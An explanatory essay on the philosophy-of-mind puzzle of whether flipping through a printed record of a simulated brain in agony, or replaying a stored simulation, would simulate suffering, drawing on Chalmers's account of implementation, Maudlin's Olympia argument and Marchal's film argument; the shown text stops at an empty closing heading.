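# Would flipping through a book of printed brain states simulate suffering?

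## The thought experiment and the ideas it rests on

The flip-book of brain states is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind and in ethics. A computer simulates a human brain in agony, moment by moment, and prints a complete description of the simulated brain at each moment on a separate page. Someone binds the pages in order, and a reader flips through them. The questions are whether the flipping simulates the agony a second time and, if it does, whether anyone suffers.

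The case comes from a post on LessWrong, a web forum for rationality and philosophy. A close variant replaces the computer with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine has finished simulating the torture, and a very long book records each configuration of the tape on its own page. The question is whether flipping through the book repeats the computation, or whether somebody would have to carry it out again in some medium, such as sea shells.

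The difficulty with the flip-book is that its reader does no arithmetic, not that it is printed on paper. In a story from Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction project, volunteers also use paper, but they do the arithmetic themselves, working through a superintelligence's algorithm in pencil as a hobby.

### Why torture?

Readers of the flip-book post disagreed about whether the thought experiment should involve torture. Some thought that anyone who wants to know whether a flip-book could be conscious should ask that directly and leave the torture out. A defender answered that asking about moral relevance gives people a decision to make, whereas asking about consciousness makes them classify things using a concept that nobody has specified well. The reply was that most such decisions will depend anyway on how people classify things.

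The rejoinder is mostly right. If only suffering could make the flipping wrong, nobody can decide whether to flip without some view on whether flipping produces suffering. But a definition can't settle the decision. A philosopher can stipulate that "conscious" covers flip-books, or that it doesn't, and a person holding the book still won't know whether to put it down. The decision also doesn't require certainty, since people can act sensibly on a small chance of doing harm without first settling what the thing in front of them is.

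The same dispute came up in the comments on *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, a LessWrong post from 2014 or earlier that poses a related problem. One commenter found the torture distasteful and proposed discussing any experience instead. The post's author replied that it was unclear what "John experiences X" means, and that an ethical question shows the dispute is about more than terminology. Another commenter offered a version without ethics, in which you are the man whose brain your enemies have scanned, and the question is whether you should expect to feel something different depending on what they do with the scan. That version is harder to avoid, because a person can care less and less about a simulation as its hardware gets stranger, but it is odd to say that the simulation contributes less and less to what he should expect to feel.

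The choice of torture as the example can also mislead, because a bound record of a man's agony would be repellent even if everyone agreed that turning its pages hurt nobody. It therefore helps to separate three questions: whether the flipping is a simulation, whether it produces any experience, and whether that experience is suffering. A weather model simulates a storm and presumably feels nothing, so a simulation need not produce experience. Someone might also hold that the right states are enough for experience however they come about, in which case flipping could produce experience without simulating anything. Even an experience of pain need not involve suffering, since neurologists have described patients with pain asymbolia, who report pain but do not mind it. Most of the argument would be the same if the book recorded a pleasant experience, such as enjoying lunch, but the difference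 matters when deciding what anyone ought to do.

### The vocabulary

A *state* is a complete description of the simulated brain at one time step. It is like the record two chess players make when they stop for the night. They can continue the game in the morning if they have written down everything that affects it, such as where the pieces stand, whose move it is, and which side may still castle. For a Turing machine, the symbols on the tape are not enough, because what happens next also depends on the position of the machine's head and its internal setting.

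A *transition rule* fixes the next state from the present state and any input. A pedestrian crossing has one: the light for cars stays green until somebody presses the button, then turns amber, then red. Written out, with *s* for the state, *x* for the input and *f* for the rule, it has the form

s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t)).

In a *run*, something computes each state from the previous one using the transition rule. For example, someone carries out a run when they start with £100 at 5 per cent annual interest and calculate each year's balance from the last, getting £105, then £110.25, then £115.76. The *trace* of a run is the ordered list of its states, without the rule. In this example, the trace is the list of balances without the interest rate.

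A comment under *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, another LessWrong post, applies the thought experiment to a whole brain. An electronic brain made of artificial neurons runs for a while on some input, and a log records every change of state in every neuron. On computationalist assumptions, the brain has a vivid experience of colours and sounds as it runs. The brain's activity during that time is the run, and the log contains the trace. A *flip-book* is a trace printed one state to a page, with pages that a reader turns in order.

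*Playback* means loading the states of a stored trace into a machine's memory one after another, without computing them. A recording of a snooker match is an everyday example. The red ball moves on the screen because the file contains its next position. The white ball on the screen seems to knock it into the pocket but doesn't cause it to move.

Run and playback do not quite exhaust the possibilities. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, imagines a djinn that wants a human being to suffer and sets about computing the man's successive quantum states. It begins with the Schrödinger equation, the law by which quantum states change in time, and takes as many small steps as accuracy requires. Then it finds a shortcut. Once it has solved a monstrous matrix problem, it knows the energy states of the whole system and how much weight each carries, and the state at any time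 *t* follows directly:

ψ(t) = Σ cₙ exp(−iEₙt/ħ) φₙ

Here each φₙ is an energy state, Eₙ its energy, cₙ its weight and ħ a constant of nature. The djinn can use the formula to compute the state at any time directly, without computing the states in between. This makes the djinn nervous, which is reasonable. On the definition above, the new method is not a run, because no state comes from the one before. It is not playback either, because the djinn does compute each state. Anyone who says that suffering requires computation would therefore have to say what kind.

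A physical system *implements* a computation when it actually carries it out. A pocket calculator implements addition when someone enters 7 + 5 and gets 12, but a piece of paper with "7 + 5 = 12" written on it does not. The flip-book is harder to judge, in large part because there is no agreed test of implementation for hard cases. Any such test would include a *decoding*, which maps physical marks or states to states of the simulated brain, as Morse code maps dots and dashes to letters.

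A *counterfactual* is a fact about what a system would have done if its state or input had been different. Suppose a working smoke alarm and an empty alarm casing have both been silent in a kitchen all year. Only the working alarm would have sounded if the toast had burnt.

Philosophers say that one thing *supervenes* on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. A class's average mark supervenes on the pupils' marks because it cannot change unless at least one pupil's mark does, though several marks can change without changing the average. Many philosophers think that experience supervenes on physical activity in roughly this way, which makes it awkward to say that a counterfactual, something that never happened, could determine whether a system is in agony or feels nothing.

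### Whether a running simulation could be conscious

*Computationalism* is the view that performing the right computation is enough for conscious experience, whatever material carries it out. People already think this way about chess, where a game played with bottle tops on a cardboard grid is as much a game as one played with ivory pieces, but the claim is far bolder when applied to minds.

The simulations in question are whole brain emulations. In Cision's press release *Can software suffer?* (2014), Anders Sandberg, then of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains that making one involves scanning a particular brain's structure in detail, at some resolution, and building a software model from the scan that preserves the functional structure of the nervous system.

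One reason to expect such a simulation to feel is that a computer could apparently simulate everything in the brain. Neurons operate amid thermal noise, which probably disturbs them more than the small rounding errors of a good simulation would. But this supports only the claim that the software would behave like the person. To argue that it would also have experiences, many philosophers rely on a replacement argument, whose best-known form is David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red).

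Suppose a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with tiny devices that have the same connections and respond to signals just as the neurons did. The person behaves exactly as before. If her experience disappears by the end, either it vanishes suddenly when a single neuron is replaced, or it fades gradually while she, sincere and thinking clearly, keeps reporting that the colours are as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that her experience remains.

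The argument is good, but it doesn't extend to software. The surgeon's devices are still in a skull and each acts on its neighbours, whereas an ordinary computer has a processor that works through a long list of numbers about neurons. A computationalist will say that the numbers in memory affect one another in a way that preserves the same organisation. A critic can accept the argument about the surgery but reject this claim about software.

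Many critics deny that running the right computation is enough to produce consciousness. John Searle, the best known of them, pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and saw no reason to expect more from a simulation of a mind. Computationalists reply that simulating some things does reproduce them, since a simulated adding machine produces real sums. Neither example settles whether experience is more like rain or more like a sum. Critics can coherently hold, without believing in souls, that consciousness is a physical process and that it depends on physical details that a computational description leaves out.

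The flip-book is a problem mainly for computationalists. If a simulated brain feels nothing even while the computer is running, the book has no suffering to repeat, and few people will think that printing the brain states creates any. So most of the debate about flip-books is about what follows if the simulated brain did suffer during the original run.

### A ladder from torture to random bytes

*An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* makes that condition bite. It describes five scenarios:

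1. Someone seizes John Smith, scans his brain, tortures him, then restores his mind and body completely.
2. A computer simulates the scanned brain under torture for ten seconds, over and over.
3. The computer plays back the stored time steps from disk, each overwriting the last in memory.
4. It plays back the same steps in encrypted form, after everybody has lost the key.
5. It plays back the steps encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data itself.

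Torturing John Smith seems wrong even though he ends up without a scar or a memory of it. Pain is bad while it lasts, which is why it is wrong to torment a man who will die within the hour. One commenter denied that torturing Smith is wrong because the outcome is the same as if the torturer had only given himself a false memory of it, but that argument considers only what remains afterwards.

Playback under a one-time pad also seems harmless. Without the key, the bytes are statistically no different from the output of a random number generator, and there is no apparent harm in a computer writing random bytes to its memory and then erasing them.

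Four steps lead from torturing John Smith to writing noise to memory, and each looks too small to make a moral difference. The first replaces the man with a simulation, which changes the material, but computationalists hold that the material does not matter. The second replaces the simulation with playback. The machine now reads each state from disk instead of computing it, but the sequence of states is the same and so is every output, including any sound from a loudspeaker wired to the right simulated neurons. The third step, encryption, then looks like a change of file format. The fourth switches to a one-time pad, which is just another cipher, and no practical program without the key could tell its output from that of the previous cipher. Yet if none of the four steps makes a moral difference, torturing John Smith is no worse than writing noise to memory. Anyone who can't find a step that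 matters has to give up either the view that torturing him is wrong or the view that writing noise is harmless.

Unlike the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap, this one has steps that differ in kind, so each needs its own argument. People object at different steps. One commenter began to care less as soon as the man became a simulation. Several objected to the step from simulation to playback, because by then the computer has already done the computing that caused the suffering. Another was confident that any process that computes all and only the states of John Smith's brain in torture is torture, however it represents them. On that view the simulation is torture, and whether playback is too depends on whether it "computes" those states.

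Getting off between simulation and playback is the most natural choice, and even there the edge is blurry. A computer could toss a coin at every time step and either work out the next state or fetch a saved copy, and nobody who watched only the states go by could tell which it had done. Another commenter on *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* blurred the edge in a different way, with lookup tables. Imagine a gigantic table, found in space through a telescope, that lists the state of any brain after any length of torture. Reading off John Smith's entry hardly seems like hurting him. Now break the table up into one for each large region of the brain, with the results fitted together at short intervals, then one for each group of neurons, then one for each neuron. At the bottom is a table with four rows that gives the output of a single logic gate. Looking things up in enough of those,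 in the right order, is simply what a computer does when it computes. Somewhere on the way down, consulting a record has turned into running a simulation, and it is hard to say where. (The tables differ from a trace in one respect that may matter: they hold entries for cases that never come up.)

Storing the brain states digitally would take a very large amount of space but no exotic technology. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* assumes about 120 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, and one byte for each, which gives 120 terabytes per state. At one state per millisecond, that is 120 petabytes a second, so ten seconds of John Smith would take 10,000 states and 1.2 exabytes. The one-byte figure is a guess, and a synapse may well need more. The paper version is much less practical. At one character per byte and 3,000 characters per sheet, a single state would fill 40 billion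 sheets, so each "page" of the flip-book would have to be extraordinarily large or finely printed.

On the ladder, the flip-book belongs with plain playback from disk. Both start from a finished run and keep the states in their original order, and neither computes anything new. If anything, the book sits slightly lower, because during playback the same memory cells pass through the whole sequence of states, while in the book each state has its own sheet and the ink never changes. Anyone who thinks plain playback is harmless should therefore think the same of the flip-book, but someone might think the book is harmless and still worry about the changing memory cells. If the book were printed in a notation that no living person could read, it would be closer to the encrypted states one step further down.

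## What the pages store and what turning them does

John Smith's brain is too large to follow page by page, but a machine with three bits is small enough to work through completely. Call the bits *a*, *b* and *c*. Each is 0 or 1, so the machine has eight possible states. Its transition rule is

(a, b, c) → (b XOR c, a, b)

XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. At each step, the old *a* and *b* move one place to the right, the old *c* drops off the end, and the new first bit is the old *b* XOR the old *c*.

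If the machine starts at 100, the last two bits match, so the new first bit is 0 and the old 1 and 0 shift one place right, giving 010. The last two bits now differ, so the new first bit is 1 and the state becomes 101. They differ again at the next step, which gives 110. Printing these states one to a page makes a four-page flip-book of 100, 010, 101 and 110.

A reader can learn from this book what follows 100, 010 and 101, but not what follows 110, which is on the last page, or 000, 001, 011 and 111, which never appear. Any of the eight states might follow each of those five, so 8⁵ = 32,768 different transition rules fit the book. Assuming that the machine is simple isn't enough to identify the rule. She may notice that two of the bits only shift along, and look for a simple rule that sets the first. But OR, which gives 1 if at least one of two bits is 1, fits the pages as well as XOR does.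 The two differ only when *b* and *c* are both 1, which never happens in this book.

A longer book would narrow the possibilities. From 110 the machine goes to 111, 011, 001 and back to 100, so an eight-page book would fix the successors of seven states and leave only 000 open. The publisher could also print the rule inside the cover. The book would then contain a complete description of the machine, but turning its pages would be the same activity as before. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in 1895. In his dialogue, Achilles tries to get a tortoise to accept the conclusion of an argument by adding a premise that says the conclusion follows. The tortoise accepts the premise and still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles adds another, and so on without end. Somebody has to draw the inference, just as somebody or something has to apply the machine's rule.

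### Altering a page

Suppose someone changes page two from 010 to 011. A machine in state 011 would go on to 001, but page three of the book still reads 101, as it would no matter what was put on page two.

In the run, each state causes the next. The machine's circuits, by holding 010, bring it about that they hold 101 a moment later. No page has any such effect on its neighbour. Each page got its ink from the corresponding state of the earlier run, so the arrows of cause and effect look like this:

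```
run:     100   →   010   →   101   →   110
          ↓         ↓         ↓         ↓
book:   page 1    page 2    page 3    page 4
```

The contents of pages two and three are related because the machine's second state led to both, not because one page caused the other. Similarly, a drop in air pressure both lowers a barometer's needle and brings a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand won't bring rain. Turning the pages only brings them into view in the order the binder fixed, and it would do the same for any other pages.

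By coincidence, 101 is what follows 011 under the OR rule. Someone who opened the altered book in the middle would find two pages that obey OR, though nobody has built an OR machine and changing the book with a pen didn't create one. States can conform to a rule that nothing is applying, so looking at them isn't enough to tell whether anything is applying it. To find that out, one has to change something and see what else changes.

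Some commenters on *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* used this kind of test to distinguish a simulation from playback. One imagined cosmic rays flipping a bit in the computer. The error can spread through the rest of a simulation, but in playback it is gone by the next frame. Another argued that torture requires at least a causal chain from torturer to victim, so that changing what the torturer does changes what happens to the victim, and that loading frames from a disk breaks this chain. Suffering doesn't require a torturer, as a migraine shows, but the commenter is right that playback lacks this causal connection. It is also missing within the victim, because the simulated alarm is loaded from the disk rather than produced by the simulated injury.

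### Chalmers's test for implementation

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, builds this kind of dependence into the definition of implementation. On his account, a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. This requires a mapping from the system's physical states to the computation's formal states. For every transition in the computation's table, it must be true that if the system were in a physical state that maps to the first formal state, this would reliably cause it to enter one that maps to the second. Any inputs and outputs must match in the same way.

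The three-bit machine has eight such conditionals, including those for states it may never reach. A computation whose state has 1,000 components, with ten possible values each, has at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditionals. Chalmers also requires separate components of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the system, most naturally different regions, and those parts to affect one another as the rule prescribes.

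Without the requirement about parts, something very like a flip-book would pass. You could write each of the seven states that the machine cycles through on a card and mount the cards in order on a rotary desk index. Turning the wheel from 010 always brings up 101, and turning it from 001 always brings up 100 again. The state 000 leads only to itself, so it gets a second wheel with a single card. If each card counts as one indivisible state, all eight conditionals hold. But the next card depends on the wheel's position, not on the bits written on the cards. If you change the last bit of 010 to make 011, the wheel still brings up 101, whereas the machine would go to 001. Chalmers thinks that automata with indivisible states and no input are the wrong tool for describing minds because they have no internal structure.

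Chalmers grants that every physical system implements some computation, even if only a trivial one. The book and the hand turning its pages implement a counter, which advances by one with each page and reaches 10,000 for ten seconds of John Smith's brain states. They would implement the same counter if the pages were blank.

A film fails in the same way. If someone paints a moustache on an actor in one frame, he is still clean-shaven in the next. When a computer plays the states back from disk, the same memory cells take on one state after another, but the only computation is copying. The computer reads each block from the disk and writes it over the last one, so an altered bit in memory lasts only until the next write.

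Some kinds of playback do make each state depend on the one before. Video files save space by storing many frames only as changes from other frames, and someone could store the three-bit trace the same way, as a starting state of 100 followed by instructions to flip the first two bits, then all three, then the last two. If the second state is changed to 011, flipping all three bits gives 100. The change does affect the next state, but the transition rule would have produced 001. So each state has to depend on the previous one in the specific way the transition rule describes.

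A single alteration can't establish that, either. A comment under *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* describes a computer that fetches parts of each state from storage and recomputes the rest. A three-bit version might compute the first bit and fetch the other two. If it is set to 011 at the second step, it goes to 001, as it should, but if it is set to 110 at the same step, it goes to 101 instead of 111. Anyone who tried only the first alteration would mistake it for the real machine, which is a good reason to require, as Chalmers does, that all the conditionals hold.

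### The same states and the same outputs

A defender of playback can answer that all of this concerns events outside the simulated mind. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, a forum post that draws on Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, describes a case designed to make this answer as strong as possible. A mind and its surroundings exist inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by a simple rule. The automaton has no input or output. A computer runs it, records every frame and then plays the frames back, loading each one in exactly the time it took to calculate. During playback, the memory holds the same patterns, in the same order, for the same lengths of time. The post tentatively concludes that the mind would be conscious during playback too, since it is hard to see why calculating the frames should matter.

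This is right about the memory, but the memory is only part of the machine. Suppose clerks in one office calculate each day's figures from the previous day's, and every morning a courier brings copies of their papers to a second office and files them there. The filing cabinets in both offices hold the same papers on the same days, but only the first office does any accounting.

The comparison doesn't prove that experience needs the equivalent of the clerks. Someone may hold that the right states in the right order are enough, but that view differs from computationalism, and anyone who holds it has to decide whether states merely stored on the disk are also enough.

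Playback produces the same screams as the run only while nobody interferes, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Someone who heard a scream during the run and switched off the simulated pain would soon hear the screaming stop. During playback, she could change the current frame however she liked and the screaming would go on. If the simulation has no inputs, as in the cellular automaton, nobody can interfere, and it may seem odd for that unused possibility to matter. The philosopher Tim Maudlin turned this worry into a well-known argument. Even then, the run and the playback differ in what actually happens, because the processor works out each frame from the last during the run but only copies frames during playback.

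As a further counterpoint, the forum post describes a recording that includes the state of every transistor in the computer while it works out the transitions, played back by a larger computer. This would answer the complaint that playback leaves out some of the states. It doesn't restore the missing dependence, because the recorded transistors don't switch one another. Changing a transistor's recorded state in frame 500 would not change frame 501.

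The author also suspects that the automaton's rule is too simple, and too unlike biology, to be what consciousness requires. Taken alone, it surely is, but the rule is also how one simulated neuron affects another. Changing the cells that make up a synapse may, many steps later, make a neuron on the other side fire or stay quiet. In playback, what happens at the synapse makes no difference to the neuron.

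### What the reader does

Turning the pages or calculating the states by hand takes a minute with three bits, but either would take far longer for John Smith's brain. A single millisecond of his brain would fill 40 billion sheets. At a tenth of a millimetre each, they would make a stack 4,000 kilometres high, and turning one sheet a second would take nearly 1,300 years. Calculating the next state by hand, at one synapse a second, would take about 3.8 million years for all 120 trillion synapses. Calculating ten seconds of torture would take about 38 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

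Flipping the pages takes no understanding, and wind could do it. Suppose instead that the reader understands every page of John Smith's book. She knows that he is in pain and where it hurts, and she may well be upset. That distress is hers, and it comes from activity in her own brain. But her understanding has no effect on the next page, which is already printed. She is like someone who replays an old chess game and sees why each move was good. If she works out the next page in her head before she turns to it, she has begun to calculate, which is a different activity from understanding the page in front of her.

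A reader who calculates by hand needs only the first page and the rule. Starting from 100, she writes 010, then applies the rule to each new state to get 101 and 110. She can go on to 111, which isn't in the book. If someone changes her 010 to 011 before she applies the rule to it, she will write 001 next. This is a run in the full sense, and on Chalmers's account, if she is reliable, she and her paper implement the machine.

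That proviso matters because a high voltage on a wire makes the next logic gate switch, but marks on paper don't make anyone carry out the next step, and a person would lose interest long before finishing one millisecond of a brain's activity. Still, this is a doubt about people's reliability, and a sufficiently dutiful clerk, with colleagues to catch her mistakes, could be as reliable as the case requires.

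Many people will still find it unbelievable that pencil marks could give rise to a mind, partly because they picture one person at a desk with a few sheets of paper. If the calculation ran fast enough for anyone to hold a conversation with the simulated man, there would be so much paper that the clerk would be hidden from view. Correcting the picture weakens the intuition but doesn't refute it. However, experience does arise from wet tissue passing chemicals around, which doesn't look like a promising source either.

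### Einstein's book and the Chinese room

Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", which appeared in *The Mind's I* (1981), describes a book that resembles the flip-book but works quite differently. It has a page for each of Einstein's neurons, listing the neuron's connections, how much stimulation it needs to fire, and how these numbers change with use. To ask Einstein a question, the reader looks up how its sounds would affect his auditory neurons, follows the effects from page to page, and works out what his mouth would have done. The reader can get answers that Einstein never gave in his life.

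Each page of Hofstadter's book describes one neuron, while each page of the flip-book describes the whole brain at one moment. The flip-book's first page, combined with the transition rule and a way of handling input, would be much like Hofstadter's book, and the remaining pages would be unnecessary. Asking the flip-book a question at page 400 doesn't change page 401, which is already printed. Hofstadter's book can produce answers to new questions, but only when a reader follows its rules.

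John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, also has a reader who calculates. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching and copying symbols to produce answers that a native speaker might have written. He understands none of it, and Searle concludes that carrying out a program can't be enough for understanding. If the man instead handed out prepared answers in a fixed order, that would be equivalent to flipping through a book, and his answers would stop fitting at the first unexpected question. Searle's argument is about the reader who calculates, so rejecting it doesn't by itself give a reason to think that flipping pages produces understanding.

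The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still wouldn't understand a word. Chalmers defends the reply by extending his replacement argument. Tiny demons take over the neurons' work, then one demon takes over from two neighbours, and so on until a single demon maintains the whole organisation, using marks on paper or its own memory. If experience changed along the way, one could fit a switch between an earlier and a later version of some part. Flipping it back and forth would make the subject's experience alternate between, for example, red and blue, but she wouldn't notice, because her thoughts, reports and reactions would stay the same. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the experience survives to the end.

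A critic could object to the step in which the demons merge. At the start, the parts of the brain act on one another, but by the end, slips of paper lie still until the demon changes them. The critic could say that the causal organisation has gone and only an up-to-date description of it remains. But the numbers in a computer's memory also lie still until the processor changes them, so the critic should say the same about the original simulation. Harnad (2012) accepts this in *The causal topography of cognition*, arguing that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it. If he is right, neither the computer nor the clerk ever hurt John Smith's copy.

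If Chalmers is right, the clerk's work does produce experience, but the experience isn't hers. He describes the demon as a "causal facilitator" that ensures the states stand in the right causal relations to one another. The experiences belong to the system the demon keeps going. Even when the demon does everything in its head, it doesn't share them, just as it wouldn't share the experiences of an ant that had crawled into its skull. This seems right about whose experiences they are, whether or not one accepts the rest of his view. The clerk works out the states of a copy of John Smith, in which injury leads to alarm and alarm leads to a scream, so any agony her work causes would be the copy's.

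### The reader who checks

The reader is therefore computing if she calculates each page from her own last result, but not if she only flips through the book or understands it. It is harder to say whether she is computing when she checks the book. Using the rule and a pencil, she works out from page one that page two should read 010, turns the page, sees that it does and ticks it. Then she works out what should be on page three.

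She applies the rule at every step, but she carries out a run only if she applies it each time to her own previous result. She is then doing the full calculation and using the book to check her answers. If she instead applies the rule to the state printed on each page, she is doing a series of separate calculations, each starting from a state the original run produced.

When page two is changed to 011, the two checkers find different numbers of errors. The checker who continues from her own results gets 010, 101 and 110, and finds one error. The checker who starts from each printed page finds two, because she calculates that page two should have been 010 and page three should have been 001. The later pages match her results because she calculates page four from the printed page three, not from her own 001.

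With John Smith's book, the second checker would carry out 9,999 simulations, each a millisecond long. It is doubtful that these add up to ten seconds of pain, or that a millisecond is long enough for any pain at all. But a computer could save its state to disk after every step and load it again before the next, and few computationalists would think that this interrupted the run. The computer loads a state it has just written, while the checker loads one that an earlier machine wrote, but in a correct book that state is identical to the one the checker has just computed.

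If the second checker had an eraser and corrected any page that disagreed with her result before going on, her result would determine what she read next. On Chalmers's account, she would then be running the simulation, with the book as her scratch paper. But if the book had no mistakes, she would never use the eraser, and she would make the same pencil marks as a checker without one who had an identical book. By Chalmers's conditionals, only the checker with the eraser would be simulating John Smith.

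## Whether unused alternatives can matter

It is strange to think that a man's agony could depend on an eraser that a reader never takes out of their pocket. The most natural explanation of why playing back a recording feels nothing, when the original run did, is strange in the same way. Many people would say that the recording can't go any other way, whatever anyone does to one of its states. But nobody did anything to its states, so this explanation relies on something that never happened, and events that never happen don't usually affect whether someone is in pain.

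Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turned this worry into an argument that no computational theory of consciousness can be right. He asks how little a machine can do while still running a given program. His example uses water troughs and clockwork, but his argument doesn't rely on it seeming absurd that troughs could feel, since he finds it just as puzzling that neurons do.

### Klara and Olympia

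Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true:

1. *Sufficiency*: for any kind of experience, there is a program and some starting data such that every machine that runs the program on that data has the experience while it runs.
2. *Necessity*: nothing has an experience unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
3. *Supervenience*: two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity over some period have the same experiences during it, if they have any.

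Sufficiency is computationalism with the starting data specified. Necessity is a further claim, and someone could accept sufficiency without it. Maudlin thinks a computationalist needs both, because if things that compute nothing of interest could also be conscious, computation wouldn't be what distinguishes conscious things from unconscious ones. Some evidence supports supervenience, since stimulating part of a brain can cause pain at that moment. Supervenience also implies that placing an inert object near someone, without affecting them, can't start or stop a toothache.

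Klara is a Turing machine that runs the toothache program. It is made of clockwork, is perhaps as large as the solar system, and uses a row of water troughs as its tape. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it and writes by filling or draining it.

Maudlin first rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache, and gives Klara a map so it can still find them. If Klara visits trough 5, then trough 9, then trough 5 again, he sets out three troughs and connects the first and third with a pipe, so that they always have the same water level and count as one address. During the toothache, Klara's reading head now moves along the row from left to right.

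A much simpler machine, Olympia, could make the same changes to the water. It is a mechanical arm that travels along the row with a hose. Where Klara would have emptied a trough, the arm hits a rod that pulls out the plug. Where Klara would have filled one, the hose fills it, and where Klara would have left an empty one alone, a barrier diverts the water. Maudlin rules out arbitrary definitions of a state, such as saying that a rock on a table changes state at 12:01 because its second minute there counts as a new state. Olympia meets this standard because the arm really is in a new place at each step and the troughs go through the right changes.

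So far, Olympia is a form of playback. The arm moves the same way whatever the troughs contain, and Maudlin agrees that no computationalist should call this a genuine computation. But he can add the missing alternatives.

He puts a float in every trough and latches it at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes. The float then moves only if the level is wrong, pulling a chain that yanks a block of wood out of the gears of a spare copy of Klara. That copy is stopped at this step of the program, with its head in this trough. Once unblocked, it carries on from the altered data, while another chain stops the arm. Each trough has one spare copy, and one more takes over when the arm reaches the end of the row.

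Olympia now responds correctly to any data. Maudlin then defines its state so that it counts as running Klara's program. If a copy of Klara is running, Olympia is in the same state as that copy. Otherwise, it is in the state Klara would have been in at the trough the arm is passing. Under this definition, every conditional in the program's table holds.

### Idle machinery and a rusty chain

Suppose the troughs contain exactly the data that gave Klara a toothache. The arm moves along the row, and each float stays still when the arm releases it. None of the copies starts, their gears don't touch, and the chains stay slack.

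With its spare copies, Olympia runs the program on the right data, so by sufficiency it has a toothache. Without them, the arm performs no nontrivial computation, so by necessity Olympia has no toothache. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so by supervenience the experience must be the same too. At least one of the three claims must therefore be false.

Maudlin gives two cases in which a very small physical change disables the spare copies, because removing such enormous copies might seem bound to make a difference. In one, somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the motionless gear teeth of each copy, without touching them. If a chain ever pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal, so Olympia can no longer respond correctly to other data. In the other, the chains slowly rust as Olympia repeats the toothache, until one day they are so weak that a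 pull would break them. A computationalist has to say that the toothache stopped that day, even though nobody pulled the chains.

A computationalist might answer that changing what a system would do already changes its physical activity. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball machine. A ball released from the same place at the same speed will bounce off the same pins every time. Removing a few pins that the ball never comes near would change how it moves on other paths, but not on this one. He also imagines two perfect recordings of a person's brain activity, made before and after someone cuts a neural connection. The connection played no part in the activity either time, and the recordings match down to the last neuron. It would be extraordinary if the person had been conscious the first time and not the second.

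These cases are persuasive, and we can construct a similar one for the flip-book. We could put a sensor and a switched-off computer behind every page, and load each computer with the state that its page should show. If anyone altered a page, the sensor would start the computer, which would stop the flipping and calculate the remaining states from the altered one. Nobody alters a page, so all 10,000 computers stay off and the reader flips through the book as before. But by a definition like Maudlin's, she is now running the simulation. If flipping the pages caused no suffering before the computers were added, it is hard to believe that it does now.

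Chalmers requires the parts of a computation to correspond to parts of the system, which might exclude this combination of book and computer. The simulated brain would be on paper as long as nothing went wrong and in the computer if something did, and he could forbid a mapping that switches from one to the other. But a general ban on switching would exclude too much, because a bank's program can move to a backup computer in another city without anyone thinking that it has stopped.

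Somebody also has to work out where to put Olympia's rods and barriers, and the obvious way is to run Klara first. A mailing-list message headed *Re: Maudlin's argument* quotes the complaint that Maudlin has thereby smuggled himself into the machine, which is no longer simple. Olympia does owe its simplicity to earlier work, just as the flip-book does. But if that work involved a toothache, it was over before Olympia's arm moved, and the question is whether running Olympia produces a second toothache.

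### Marchal's film

Bruno Marchal had presented a related argument in French in 1988, using a film as the recording. Standish (2016) describes it in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*. An artificial brain is a network of units, set in a glass plate, that signal to one another with light. A camera films the network while the brain has an experience. Marchal then cuts some of the connections and projects the film back onto the plate, so that light from the projector excites each unit exactly when its neighbours would have. The units go through the same states as before.

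By the end, the projector supplies all the activity and the plate affects nothing, so Marchal removes the plate. The lamp then only lights up the film, so he turns it off, leaving a strip of film moving through a dark projector. Because motion is relative, this is equivalent to a film that stays still while an observer moves past it. If experience depended only on physical activity, the film would be conscious whenever somebody moved past it and at no other time. On the same assumption, if the pages of a flip-book were pinned along a corridor, a reader could start the suffering by walking past them and stop it by standing still.

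The conclusion is absurd, but two of the steps towards it are weaker than they look. When the projector takes over from the connections, each unit's states stay the same but their causes change. Someone who thinks that experience depends on physical activity can count those causes as part of the activity and reject the argument at this step. Removing the plate is also hard to justify, because it removes physical activity that the experience might depend on. Even if the plate affects nothing else, its units still light up, just as the last domino in a row still falls without knocking anything over.

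Standish has another doubt. Because of where the film came from, it would have been different if the experience had been different, so in one sense the experience does supervene on the film. Marchal replies by asking about a particular time and place. Projecting the film tonight doesn't make the experience happen in tonight's projection room. It is sensible to treat the flip-book the same way. Its pages would be different if John Smith's copy had felt something else, but the same is true of an honest diary, and reading a diary doesn't make its author suffer again.

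Marchal and Maudlin both find that computationalism, the view that running the right program is enough for experience, conflicts with the view that experience depends on physical activity. Maudlin therefore rejects computationalism. Marchal keeps it and denies that experience depends on matter. He holds that experience belongs to computations as mathematical objects, and that the physical world is an appearance to be explained in terms of those computations.

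Marchal also reaches this conclusion by another route. A program that he calls the universal dovetailer runs the first step of the first program, then the first step of the second and the second step of the first, and so on, so that it eventually reaches every step of every possible program. If the universe were large enough to run it, every possible experience would occur, and the hardware would explain nothing about what anyone observes. He uses the film to cover universes too small to run the dovetailer. A serious drawback of Marchal's view is that if the agony needs no physical process, switching off the computer doesn't obviously spare anybody.

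### Bishop's robots

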